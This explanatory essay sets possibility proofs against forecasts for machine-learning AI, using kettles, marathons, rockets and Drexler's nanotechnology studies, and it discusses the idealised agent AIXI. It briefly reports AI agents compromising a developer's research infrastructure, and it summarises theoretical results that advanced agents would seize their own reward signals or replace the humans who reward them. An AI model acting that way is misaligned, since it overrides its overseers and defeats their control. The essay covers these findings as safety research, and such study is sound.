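# Possibility proofs and forecasts for AI capabilities that come from machine learning

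## Possibility claims, bounds and forecasts

A possibility proof is an argument that something can exist or that people could build it, with no claim about whether or when they will. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability. People who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use both. Some analyse a design on paper, or point to the human brain, and conclude that a machine could reach a certain level of ability. Others study the record of existing systems and conclude that machines will reach that level by a certain year.

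The difference matters for AI because developers train modern systems rather than designing them part by part, the way engineers design a bridge. In training, a computer automatically adjusts billions of numbers in the system until it does well on examples. The developers then learn what it can do, largely by testing it. Researchers disagree about what they can infer about systems made this way from a proof that something can be built.

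### Four claims about one capability

An AI that did a research engineer's whole job at an AI company would pick an idea worth testing, write the code, run the experiment, work out why it failed and decide what to try next. Part of this already exists. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions.

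Here are four claims someone might make about the whole job, from weakest to strongest:

1. Physical law permits a machine that does it.
2. People could build such a machine at a stated cost, say a hundred billion dollars.
3. A given training method, say today's method with a thousand times the computation, would produce one within that budget.
4. Someone will have produced one, by that method and within that budget, by the end of March 2028.

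Each claim implies the ones above it and none of the ones below. (Real forecasts usually leave the method open, so they are a little weaker than the last line. An automated researcher that came out of some quite different technique would still meet OpenAI's date.)

The word "can" does not distinguish between these claims. Philosophers call something physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) places practical possibility, which depends on particular circumstances, inside that wider class. The same encyclopedia's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives two examples of what cannot be done: traveling faster than light, and getting from London to New York in under an hour. Physical law allows the second, which would need less than a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, but nobody has built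 a plane that fast. A machine that did the research engineer's job but drew the whole world's electricity supply would be similar, because physical law permits it but a hundred billion dollars would not buy it.

Suppose instead that an affordable computer could do the job with the right program. A training method might still never produce that program. The data might contain too few examples of long research projects, or training might produce a program that passes the developers' tests but fails at the work. From here on, a capability counts as reachable by training only if a given training method would actually produce it with affordable data and computation.

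Even if a method would work, someone has to use it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plans. They assume separately that developers will stay with the current approach to building AI, that progress will not stop at human level, and that the dates are uncertain. They cite an analysis that found no technical barrier to a training run in 2030 with ten thousand times the computation used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, but add that this is not evidence that developers will be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. They argue separately that the spending is plausible, because pay for labour makes up over half of world output and the reward for automating it would be enormous. The assumption that developers will spend the money is a linking premise, which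 is an added assumption that takes an argument from "possible" to "likely" or "soon".

Security problems, as well as a lack of money, can delay the date a capability arrives. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, although the training method worked as well as before.

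### Ceilings, bounds and headroom

Arguments about what is possible often end in a bound, a statement that some quantity is at least or at most a certain amount. Several kinds of bound are common, and examples from a kitchen can illustrate most of them.

The ceiling is the best performance that physical law permits at a task. A three-kilowatt kettle cannot boil a litre of tap water in less than about 110 seconds, because the water must absorb about 335 kilojoules of heat. A lower bound on the ceiling is a level of performance shown to be possible. If the kettle has boiled the litre in 130 seconds, the best possible time is 130 seconds or less. Headroom is the distance between present performance and the ceiling, which is about 20 seconds for this kettle.

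An upper bound on difficulty is an amount of time, computation or search known to be enough. For example, anyone can open a three-digit combination lock in at most 1,000 tries, which takes less than an hour and a half at five seconds a try. A forecast comes with a date or a probability, for example that the water in a kettle will very probably have boiled by five past eight. Making that forecast requires knowing whether anyone will switch the kettle on, which is not part of the physics of kettles.

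A bound can be far from the actual value, though it is easily mistaken for an estimate. A three-digit combination lock takes at most 1,000 tries to open, but a thief who tries the combinations one by one will need about 500 on average, and one who notices which digits are worn may need a dozen. Similarly, the best achievable performance may be slightly higher than what has been demonstrated, or much higher.

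Chess gives a lower bound of this kind for AI. Shah and colleagues report that the best chess program reached a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any human has held is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The ceiling for chess is therefore well above the best human, but these ratings don't show how far above. For computing hardware, physicists have estimated the ceiling itself. One calculation that Shah and colleagues cite implies that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months past the year 2250, and a looser one would allow the doubling to continue for 600 years. Shah and colleagues do not expect physical limits to meaningfully affect when advanced AI arrives, because present machines are so far below either limit.

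For most tasks nobody can calculate the ceiling, so people estimate it from past performance. For the marathon, Angus (2019), in *A Statistical Timetable for the Sub–2-Hour Marathon*, fitted a curve that flattens towards a limit and used it to produce both a forecast and an estimated ceiling. The model gave a one-in-ten chance that a man would run an official marathon in under two hours by May 2032. The estimated ceiling for men, according to Monash University's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032*, was 1:58:05, which was 2.9% below the record at the time.

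In April 2026 Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, eleven seconds ahead of Yomif Kejelcha, according to NDTV's *Sebastian Sawe's 1:59:30 Masterclass* (2026). Angus had already brought the expected date forward to March 2027, and after the race he suggested a new limit of about 1:54, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lowering the marathon mark*. Although the runners had become faster, the estimated room for improvement on Sawe's time grew from 85 seconds under the old limit to about five and a half minutes under the new one. Sawe's time remains a lower bound on the performance ceiling, whatever limit later models estimate.

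The forecast is harder to score. Something with a one-in-ten chance happens one time in ten, so the London result counts against the 2019 model without refuting it. The newspaper left out the probability and described the original forecast as a prediction that nobody would break two hours until 2032, which made the forecast look bolder and more wrong than it was.

### Why one example is enough

A working example proves that something is possible, because whatever is actual is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* notes that most philosophers accept this. A possibility proof that points to a working example is an existence proof. It does not require a theory of how the thing works. For example, people who watched birds knew that heavy bodies could fly long before anyone understood lift.

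Failure to find an example is much weaker evidence. The philosopher Karl Popper made this point about claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of someone who fails to see a unicorn in one place, which does not establish that there are none elsewhere. How much a failed search proves depends on how many of the possibilities it covered. Someone who has tried all 1,000 combinations on a lock knows that none of them opens it. Nobody can search all possible AI systems this way, since even a toy network with a thousand adjustable numbers, each limited to ten values, has 10<sup>1000</sup> possible settings. When an attempt to train an ability into a network fails, the developers learn something about that method with that data and that much computation, but far less about whether a machine could have the ability at all.

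An existence proof covers only the conditions of its example. Eliud Kipchoge proved that a human could run the marathon distance in under two hours when he ran it in 1:59:40 in Vienna in 2019. But he ran in a specially controlled exhibition, and as KBC's *Sabastian Sawe’s sub-two-hour marathon ratified by World Athletics* explains, the time was never eligible as a record. No one showed that it could be done under race rules until Sawe did, more than six years later.

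Before a machine exists, people cannot prove it is possible by pointing to a working example of it, so they have to argue in some other way. They can use exploratory engineering, Eric Drexler's term for showing what known physical law permits by analysing designs that nobody can build yet. Or they can point to a working example of another kind, as many do with the human brain.

### How training works

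Almost all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation, arranged in layers of simple units, that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Each connection between two units has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. What the network can do depends on these weights. A network that translates French may produce gibberish if its weights are changed, even if its layout stays the same.

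Training is the automatic adjustment of the weights until the network does well on data or tasks, and the smallest possible case is enough to see how it goes. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times its input. The developer supplies one example: for the input 3, the right answer is 6. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 3. The developer has chosen to measure error as the square of the miss, which makes it 9. Next the computer works out the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error changes as *w* changes:

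slope = 2 × (3*w* − 6) × 3 = −18 when *w* = 1

The minus sign means that a larger *w* would give a smaller error. The computer then applies a fixed rule:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes from 1 to 1.18, and the error falls from 9 to about 6. After twenty steps, *w* is about 1.98 and the error is almost zero. The developer chose the form of the calculation, the example, the measure of error and the step size, but did not enter the final weight, which the procedure calculated.

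Large systems learn by the same kind of adjustment, applied to billions of weights at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the main stages. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the network, for example by training it further on a narrower set of examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which the network tries tasks and the computer adjusts the weights to make well-scored attempts more likely. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

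During training, the network develops patterns that no programmer put there. In a network for images, the early layers may learn to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may learn to combine these into faces or objects. Developers choose the architecture (the layout of units and connections), the data, and the objective (the measure of error or success), but they do not write the abilities that result. As OpenAI's researchers write in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

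Although the result of training a single weight is easy to predict, nobody can use the training rule, the data and the objective to work out what a finished network with billions of weights will be able to do. Developers therefore alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

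The drawings that show a bridge will stand are also instructions for building it, so an engineer who has proved that the bridge is possible has done much of the work of making one. Nobody has such drawings for a trained network. Someone might prove that a network with some setting of its weights could do a research engineer's whole job. The proof need not identify that setting, or show that training, which makes small adjustments from a random start, would ever reach it. Training can also produce an ability that nobody had thought to prove possible. So anyone who argues from what a machine could do to what training will produce, or to a date, needs a premise linking the two, and much of the disagreement about advanced AI is over which linking premises to accept.

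## Design studies: how exploratory engineering establishes that something can be built

Exploratory engineers try to prove on paper that a machine would work before anyone has the tools to build it. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who has also written about AI, described the method in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about machines the size of molecules. He called it "theoretical applied science" in an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on the same machines.

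### The possible, the achievable and the desirable

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler asked what is possible, what is achievable and what is desirable in future technology. Natural law alone limits what is possible. What is achievable also depends on what people can do now and on how technologies develop out of one another, which Drexler treated as a kind of evolution. What is desirable depends on people's hopes and fears. A design study answers only the first question.

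Drexler therefore distinguished projections, his word for claims about what is possible, from predictions. He thought attempts to predict dates and costs accurately generally failed. The space shuttle, for example, was clearly possible, but forecasts of its cost and first launch were wrong by billions of dollars and several years.

Someone can also be right about what is possible and wrong about how people will do it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics allow people to move matter atom by atom, and so to make chemicals mechanically. Biochemists later learned to make DNA to order, but they used chemical shortcuts and didn't need Feynman's tiny machines. Similarly, physicists in the mid-1950s could see that microscopic circuits were possible, but Drexler thought nobody could have foreseen the details of how factories would make them.

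He did make one limited prediction. Companies and armies gain from having better technology than their rivals, so he expected competition to push technology to the limits of physical law eventually, unless something stopped the race. This linking premise comes from a theory about competition, not from physics. One weakness is that competitors usually pay only for the next step. If a machine lies twenty steps away and the first nineteen produce nothing anyone wants to buy, competition may not lead anyone to build it. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, raised this problem for molecular machines and called the stretch without sellable products a "product desert".

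### Why engineers need only inequalities

Scientists look for exact laws, which no measurement can prove exactly right, but engineers can work with ranges. In an example from *Engines of Creation*, the designer of a suspension bridge does not need to know the exact load on a cable or the exact load that would break it. Suppose the load will be between 300 and 400 tonnes, and the cable will break at between 900 and 1,100 tonnes. The heaviest load is less than half of what the weakest cable could bear, so the cable will hold.

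Engineers create such gaps deliberately. For instance, under Hooke's law, a metal bar stretches in proportion to the pull on it. The law is only approximately true, so engineers use it to calculate how thick a bar must be and then make the bar a bit thicker.

Conclusions with this much margin can hold even if the theory behind them is replaced. Engineers still plan space flights with Newton's theory of gravity, although physicists have replaced it with Einstein's, because the difference is too small to matter. Engineers can also know how well an instrument will perform without knowing what it will find. Before anyone had built the Voyager spacecraft's cameras, scientists used the laws of optics to predict the quality of their pictures of Saturn's rings, but they could not predict what the pictures would show.

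The appendix to *Nanosystems* contains rules for rejecting designs, some of which Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology quotes in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. According to Phoenix, Drexler rejected every device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than any known material or any described by accepted physical models. The rule about materials may well exclude some machines that would work, but Drexler could accept that because he wanted only a lower bound on the best possible performance. If a stronger material is found, the real machine can be better than the one in the study.

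### Four conditions, and Leonardo's notebooks

Drexler's examples suggest that a design study needs well-established physical laws, parts whose behaviour people understand, a way to calculate what the parts will do together, and margins wide enough to cover errors in the other three.

Szabo compared exploratory engineering to theoretical computer science, in which researchers work out which problems are easy, hard or impossible and leave writing the programs to others. Exploratory engineering needs mature laws, which rules out a lot of work, and Szabo gave two examples. Designing wormholes does not qualify because the physical theory behind them is too new. Promising dramatic breakthroughs in weather forecasting does not qualify either, because the promise would depend on a new discovery. Scientists had no proven theory of long-range weather in the 1960s and still had none in 1994.

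No simple equation describes how an aircraft wing bends, so engineers divide the wing into simple pieces, calculate how each piece bends, and have a computer combine the results. *Nanosystems* builds up its analysis in a similar way on a larger scale. The early chapters cover the forces between atoms, thermal vibration, errors and energy loss. Later chapters use these results to analyse bearings, gears and pumps, and then whole factories. A mistake about the forces between atoms could therefore affect everything after it.

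In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler used Leonardo da Vinci's successful and failed designs to work out when projections succeed. Leonardo proposed ball bearings some three hundred years before people used them. He also drew gears with improved teeth almost two centuries before anyone made them, and designed chain drives almost three centuries before anyone built one of them. Slow machines of this kind depend on geometry and leverage, which he understood well. Craftsmen of his time could not make parts hard and accurate enough, but he could see that the machines would work once someone could make such parts.

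His flying machines could not have worked as he described them. The science of aerodynamics did not yet exist, so he could not calculate the forces on a wing or the power and control that an aircraft needs.

Leonardo had good reasons to trust his design for a ball bearing, even though he had no working example. For flight, he had working examples in birds, bats and bees but no reliable design, so he was right that flying machines were possible but wrong about his own. An existence proof can give someone confidence that a problem has a solution without supporting the solution they have in mind.

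The delays are as informative as the failures, because they show that a design can be sound without indicating when people will use it. Someone who studied a drawing of a ball bearing in 1500 could have correctly concluded that it would work, but could not have told from the drawing whether people would be using it in ten years or three hundred.

### The rocket equation

Drexler's favourite precedent is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who in 1903 published a paper on reaching space by rocket.

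A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. Each time it throws out one per cent of its remaining mass, it gains about one per cent of its exhaust speed, which is the speed at which the gas leaves the engine. The rocket gets lighter as it burns its propellant, so the last kilogram adds far more speed than the first. Adding up all the small gains produces the rocket equation:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

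Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the starting mass divided by the final mass is the mass ratio. Rearranging the equation gives the mass ratio that a journey requires:

mass ratio = *e*<sup>(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)</sup>

Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, which makes the mass ratio *e*<sup>2.14</sup>, or about 8.5. With an exhaust speed of only 2 km/s, the ratio is *e*<sup>4.7</sup>, or about 110. So if the rocket weighs 100 tonnes at launch, the hydrogen version has 11.8 tonnes left for tanks, engines and cargo, and the version with the slower exhaust has 0.9 tonnes.

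Suppose the tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant. The hydrogen rocket burns 88.2 tonnes of propellant and needs 8.8 tonnes of hardware, which leaves 3 tonnes for cargo. The weaker rocket would need 9.9 tonnes of hardware but has room for less than one tonne, so it can't reach orbit even without cargo.

A rocket can carry more cargo to orbit if it drops empty tanks and unneeded engines on the way up. The table shows how much a 100-tonne rocket could carry on the same assumptions, either as a single stage or as three stages that each supply a third of the speed.

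| Exhaust speed | One stage | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 km/s | 3.0 tonnes | 8.5 tonnes |
| 3.96 km/s (10% lower) | 0.2 tonnes | 6.3 tonnes |
| 2 km/s | cannot reach orbit | 0.2 tonnes |

The middle row shows why margins matter. If the engine is 10% worse than the designer hoped, the one-stage rocket loses more than 90% of its cargo, and an engine about 1% worse again would leave it unable to reach orbit. The three-stage rocket still carries more than six tonnes. A designer unsure about the engine could therefore have used the three-stage design to prove that orbit was possible, but could not have proved much with the one-stage design.

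The equation does not give the weight of the tanks and engines, so a designer had to estimate that separately. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers in the early twentieth century could do this because they understood rocket physics and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy. They did not yet have the skills or metalworking methods to make these structures, but those who studied the question were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

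Tsiolkovsky's equation showed how much propellant a rocket would need to reach a given speed, and with a good fuel the amount was large but not absurd. The equation does not cover how to pump the fuel, cool the engine or steer, or who would pay. Tsiolkovsky proposed ways to cool and steer the rocket in the same paper, but other people had to make such ideas work. The first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, on a rocket that the Soviet Union had developed to carry nuclear warheads. Nobody could have used the equation to predict how long this would take or that an arms race would bring it about.

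### The dates for nanotechnology

Drexler applied the method extensively to molecular machines. In *Engines of Creation* he proposed "assemblers", machines that would build products by putting molecules together under precise control. By *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he had dropped tiny machines that copy themselves in favour of desktop factories. He wrote that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less.

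He thought he had firmer grounds for confidence than Leonardo. Atoms of a given kind come ready-made and identical, so nobody has to machine them accurately, and physicists know the laws of ordinary matter very well. Living cells also contain working molecular machines. According to the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter of a later book on nanotechnology, people could have analysed molecular machines, though not built them, with the science of forty years earlier.

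*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), an essay on why the forecast failed, says that in 1986 Drexler gave a date thirty years away, or 2016, while MIT Technology Review says only "a few decades". Others who shared the vision also offered dates. In 1997, MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* put the products "probably" a few decades away. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the full technology around 2025. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology considered a working fabricator plausible within a decade or less. The Foresight Institute's chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* described the timetable as unpredictable and asked whether the technology would take ten years, fifty or a hundred.

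Nobody has built an assembler. The dates that have passed were wrong, which leaves the separate question of whether the design studies were.

### Did the molecular designs meet the conditions?

A National Research Council committee reviewed this question at the request of the US Congress. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), found that the technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge and might belong to the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's paper. But the committee found them hard to evaluate, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas by experiment. Calculating that a structure would be stable shows that it can exist, but not how to build it. Engineers could model the structures on a computer, but making them would require tools that did not exist.

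The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency that such factories would eventually reach. This was a serious reservation, because a design study is supposed to provide at least a lower bound on these numbers.

Much can depend on one estimate, such as the error rate. When molecules join up by random motion alone, nothing corrects the mistakes, and the committee pointed out that the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If a product has a million parts, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going in wrong, about 37% of the products will be perfect. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, only about one product in 22,000 will be. So if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, a process that looked usable can turn out to be useless, unless the factory removes faulty parts, as cells and ordinary factories do.

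Drexler welcomed the review in his 2006 letter to readers, calling it a milestone, the first time in twenty years that a competent committee had examined the evidence. In a later summary, quoted in a New Atlantis article, he acknowledged that the committee thought theoretical calculations were insufficient and wanted experiments. The same article reported that the US government had still not funded even the exploratory experiments the committee called for.

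Richard Jones, a physicist who works on soft materials, made more specific objections in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He agreed that Drexler's book contained no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it and that its proposals did not obviously break any physical law. But many vital components were "black boxes" that Drexler had not fully worked out. Jones also doubted that engineers could simply shrink gears and bearings to the size of molecules, where surfaces stick together strongly and Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules by heat, shakes everything. He thought proponents seriously underestimated these problems. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who commented on the article, added that nobody had demonstrated even one of the construction steps in *Nanosystems* in the fifteen years since researchers had first arranged single atoms.

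Jones concluded that scientists were very far from understanding the necessary science, whereas Szabo had written in 1994 that the designs needed no new scientific discoveries. If Szabo was right, molecular factories are like Leonardo's gears, and people lack only the tools to make them, but they may be closer to Leonardo's wings if people also lack the science, as Jones concluded.

It can be hard to tell which of these cases one is in. Commenters on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* disagreed about a molecular ratchet, a part that would dispense atoms one at a time. One, whose doctoral work used microscopes that can move single atoms, objected that the ratchet would sometimes run backwards. Another replied that driving it with twenty times the typical thermal energy would make this almost impossible. The chance would be roughly *e*<sup>−20</sup> per step, or one in about 500 million. (A ratchet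 taking a million steps a second would still slip backwards about every eight minutes, so the rest of the machine would have to cope with that.) The first commenter answered that people can spend a long time believing a design has only inconvenient engineering problems when the basic design is at fault.

About twenty years after his first objections, Jones called Drexler's vision "largely unrealised" in *The slow road to digital matter* and considered three explanations. Some supporters say a conservative scientific establishment blocked the research. Jones found this unconvincing, because American scientists could not have stopped anyone in China from doing it, and because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career. He gave more weight to practical difficulty, since researchers had made little progress on six technical challenges he had listed in 2005.

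His third explanation was that Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from biology. Cells are an existence proof for sophisticated molecular machines made of floppy molecules that assemble themselves and change shape in warm water, but not for Drexler's rigid gears. Researchers who borrowed the cell's methods have got further, at least in the laboratory. They have built molecular motors, for which Ben Feringa won a share of a Nobel prize in 2016, and have made structures to order out of DNA.

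The 2022 essay instead argues that the project needed a government as capable as the one that ran the Manhattan Project, and that the United States lost that ability around 1970. Private investors would not fund the research, because it might take ten or twenty years and others could copy the results.

None of this proves the machines are impossible. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* notes that researchers have published almost no experiments in recent years to test the idea, so the lack of results is weak evidence against it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when, if ever, that might happen.

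### A clear view and a long way to go

In *My Critique of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) called Drexler "absolutely right" that physical law allows this kind of manufacturing, but criticised his sense of time. Hanson pointed out that analysing the consequences of physical law tells us little about how fast people will acquire the ability. Drexler's basic conclusions are consistent with technology improving at its current rate for a few more centuries before reaching his limits, or with progress slowing tenfold and continuing for thousands of years.

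Hanson then made a rough guess that people had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no sign of acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, those figures give about 60 to 240 more years. The guess could be badly wrong, because it is hard to say what 10% of the way to a molecular factory would look like. But it is based on a rate of progress, which the design studies do not provide.

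Hanson also objected to Drexler's expectation that the technology would arrive suddenly. Drexler's main reason was that a finished molecular factory could make things very quickly. But the speed of a finished machine is different from the speed at which people develop it. Hanson replied that jet planes can circle the world quickly, but this hardly meant that the first nation with any industry could take over the world.

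The statistician Cosma Shalizi began his web page *Nanotechnology* in 1995, when he expected molecular machines to transform the world. In 2004 he added that he no longer believed this. In July 2026 he wrote that molecular technology exists and keeps improving but has not developed along Drexler's lines, and that he does not think people's stupidity or conservatism is the reason. Even researchers whom Drexler inspired have ended up with something wetter and more like chemistry. Shalizi still strongly recommends *Engines of Creation* as a model of serious speculation, and believes that actual nanotechnology would have come later or not at all without it.

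### Hand-picked successes

Supporters of exploratory engineering usually cite the same few successes, above all rockets, early computers and Leonardo's machines. People remember these designs because somebody eventually built them. To estimate a success rate, we would also have to count the designs that looked just as sound but were never successfully built. The National Research Council put space elevators, cables that would carry cargo up from the ground, in the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's rockets, and nobody has built a space elevator. An unbuilt design is also hard to count as a failure, because a possibility proof has no deadline.

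The four conditions have a similar weakness, since they come partly from cases whose outcome everyone already knew. We can easily see today that Leonardo lacked a science of aerodynamics. This was harder to notice in his own time, when no such science existed, although Drexler thinks Leonardo probably had little confidence in his aircraft anyway. A fairer test would be to collect every serious design study from some past period, have people judge which ones met the conditions without knowing what happened next, and count how many of the machines worked.

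## Design studies applied to AI, and what training changes

Drexler made an exception to his method for AI. In the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation* he conceded that programming genuine AI "will require new science" and so lies "beyond firm projection". Since nobody had a science of intelligence from which to design a program, he proposed that engineers could instead copy a brain neuron by neuron, with an electronic device in place of each connection. The copy might think even if nobody understood how.

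### A brain a million times faster

Drexler estimated the speed of such a machine by comparing its parts with the brain's. A synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another, takes thousandths of a second to respond. Experimental electronic switches in the 1980s responded 100 million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. The smaller of these two improvements limits the whole machine, so Drexler estimated that it would run about a million times faster than the brain. A compact machine might be faster still, because its signals would travel shorter distances, but he kept the conservative figure because of the heat the machine would produce.

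A brain uses about 15 watts. If the copy used as much energy per operation as a brain and worked a million times faster, it would need 15 megawatts. Drexler imagined a block the size of a coffee mug, with water rushing through it to carry the heat away. In ten seconds the machine would do

10 seconds × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000 seconds of thought

This is about 2,778 hours, or 347 eight-hour days, so the machine would get through roughly an engineer's working year every ten seconds.

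The speeds of switches and signals can be calculated from physics, as can the flow of water needed to remove 15 megawatts of heat. The power figure also rests on a guess about the energy each operation would use, which engineers could test on a single switch. The rest of the argument assumes a working mind to speed up. To copy a brain, someone would have to know which details of a neuron matter and record them for the whole brain. The copy would also have to learn, and synapses change as people learn. Drexler dealt with this by surrounding each switch with molecular machinery that could rebuild it, but that machinery depended on his assemblers, which nobody has built.

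Even a working copy would not do a year of engineering in ten seconds if the work involved experiments, because an hour-long experiment would feel to this engineer like 114 years. Drexler expected simulations and very fast assemblers to shorten the wait.

The estimate supports the claim that if a machine of this kind can do an engineer's thinking at all, physical law permits it to do so about a million times faster than a person. The figure doesn't apply to today's AI systems, because their chips don't have a separate circuit for every connection in the network. Each chip works through many connections in turn, which removes much of the speed advantage.

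### AIXI, an ideal agent

Researchers can also define a mind mathematically and study it, even if nobody can build it. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) proposed treating this as exploratory engineering, though they acknowledged stretching Drexler's term. They asked how broad classes of future AI agents would behave if built, rather than what people could build. They concentrated on relatives of AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined.

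AIXI acts in an environment it knows nothing about. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It chooses its next action as follows:

1. List every computer program that could be producing the observations and rewards.
2. Discard the programs that fail to reproduce everything that has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2<sup>−length</sup>, where the length is in bits, so that shorter programs count for more.
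4. For every possible plan, work out the total reward under each program, multiply it by the program's weight and add up the results. Take the first action of the plan with the highest sum.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 8/9 likely and the longer one as 1/9 likely. Pressing the left button earns 1 point if the shorter program is correct, and pressing the right button earns 10 points if the longer one is correct. Otherwise, a press earns nothing. The left button is worth 0.89 points on average and the right button 1.11, so AIXI presses the right one. If it earns nothing, AIXI discards the longer program and presses left from then on.

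Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and probably better than any other unbiased agent. But he called it a theory or definition rather than an algorithm. A computer can make successive guesses at AIXI's choice that eventually settle on the right one, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. For this reason, Muehlhauser and Hibbard excluded the original AIXI from exploratory engineering and used versions that need only finite computation. One rough approximation can play Pac-Man and other simple games. Muehlhauser and Hibbard noted that some experts doubt this approach will lead to human-level AI.

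AIXI's performance depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, which Hutter's definition leaves open, so AIXI doesn't mark the ceiling for intelligence. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter described a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights under which the agent is nearly certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. It never departs, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Researchers can reduce the problem by making the agent explore.

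Other simplifications in the original AIXI also matter. It stands outside the world it acts on, so nothing in the world can damage or alter it, and it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) illustrates the second simplification with a bet on the 50th digit of π. A real agent might have to bet before working out the digit, but ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about a fact that follows from what the agent already knows. Researchers have extended the theory of AIXI to agents that are part of their environment or can modify themselves.

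### What the theorems say about trained networks

Muehlhauser and Hibbard collected several results about this family of agents. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent would take direct control of the signals that reach them to receive the highest reward all the time. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains instead of eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that gets its rewards from people would try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism.

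The same researchers looked for remedies. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid wireheading if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and its goal refers to its own model of the world rather than to an incoming reward. Dewey proposed "value learners", which would learn their designers' preferences from evidence.

A theorem about a class of agents applies to a trained network only if the network belongs to that class. Large networks tend to favour simple patterns in their data, which is one reason to think they are related to such agents. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) treats AIXI as an idealised version of this tendency, and therefore as a suitable model of advanced agents. The paper uses AIXI to design an agent that learns to expect high rewards and then avoids unfamiliar situations where it might get low ones, leaving exploration to human or other mentors.

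But AIXI combines a way of predicting with a way of choosing. A preference for simple patterns makes networks resemble AIXI in how they predict, whereas Ring and Orseau's result depends on AIXI choosing actions by calculating future reward and maximising it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to assuming that systems trained by reinforcement learning choose this way. Training uses the reward to adjust the weights, but the finished network need not pursue it. Similarly, training reduced the error of the one-weight network described earlier, but the finished network only multiplies and does not aim for a small error.

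A large network might still learn to pursue reward, since a network that did so could score well in training. People have to study the network to find out whether it has. They can use the theorems about AIXI's relatives to work out what to look for, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard claimed little more than this. They compared the work to a theoretical paper from 1973, in which Butler Lampson identified the problem of stopping a program from leaking data. Computer security researchers then worked on that problem.

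### Testing trained networks against the four conditions

AIXI shows how much a researcher can derive about an agent defined by an equation. A design study needs established laws, well-understood parts, a way to calculate what the parts do together, and wide margins for error. These requirements are harder to meet for the systems that companies build, because those systems are produced by training.

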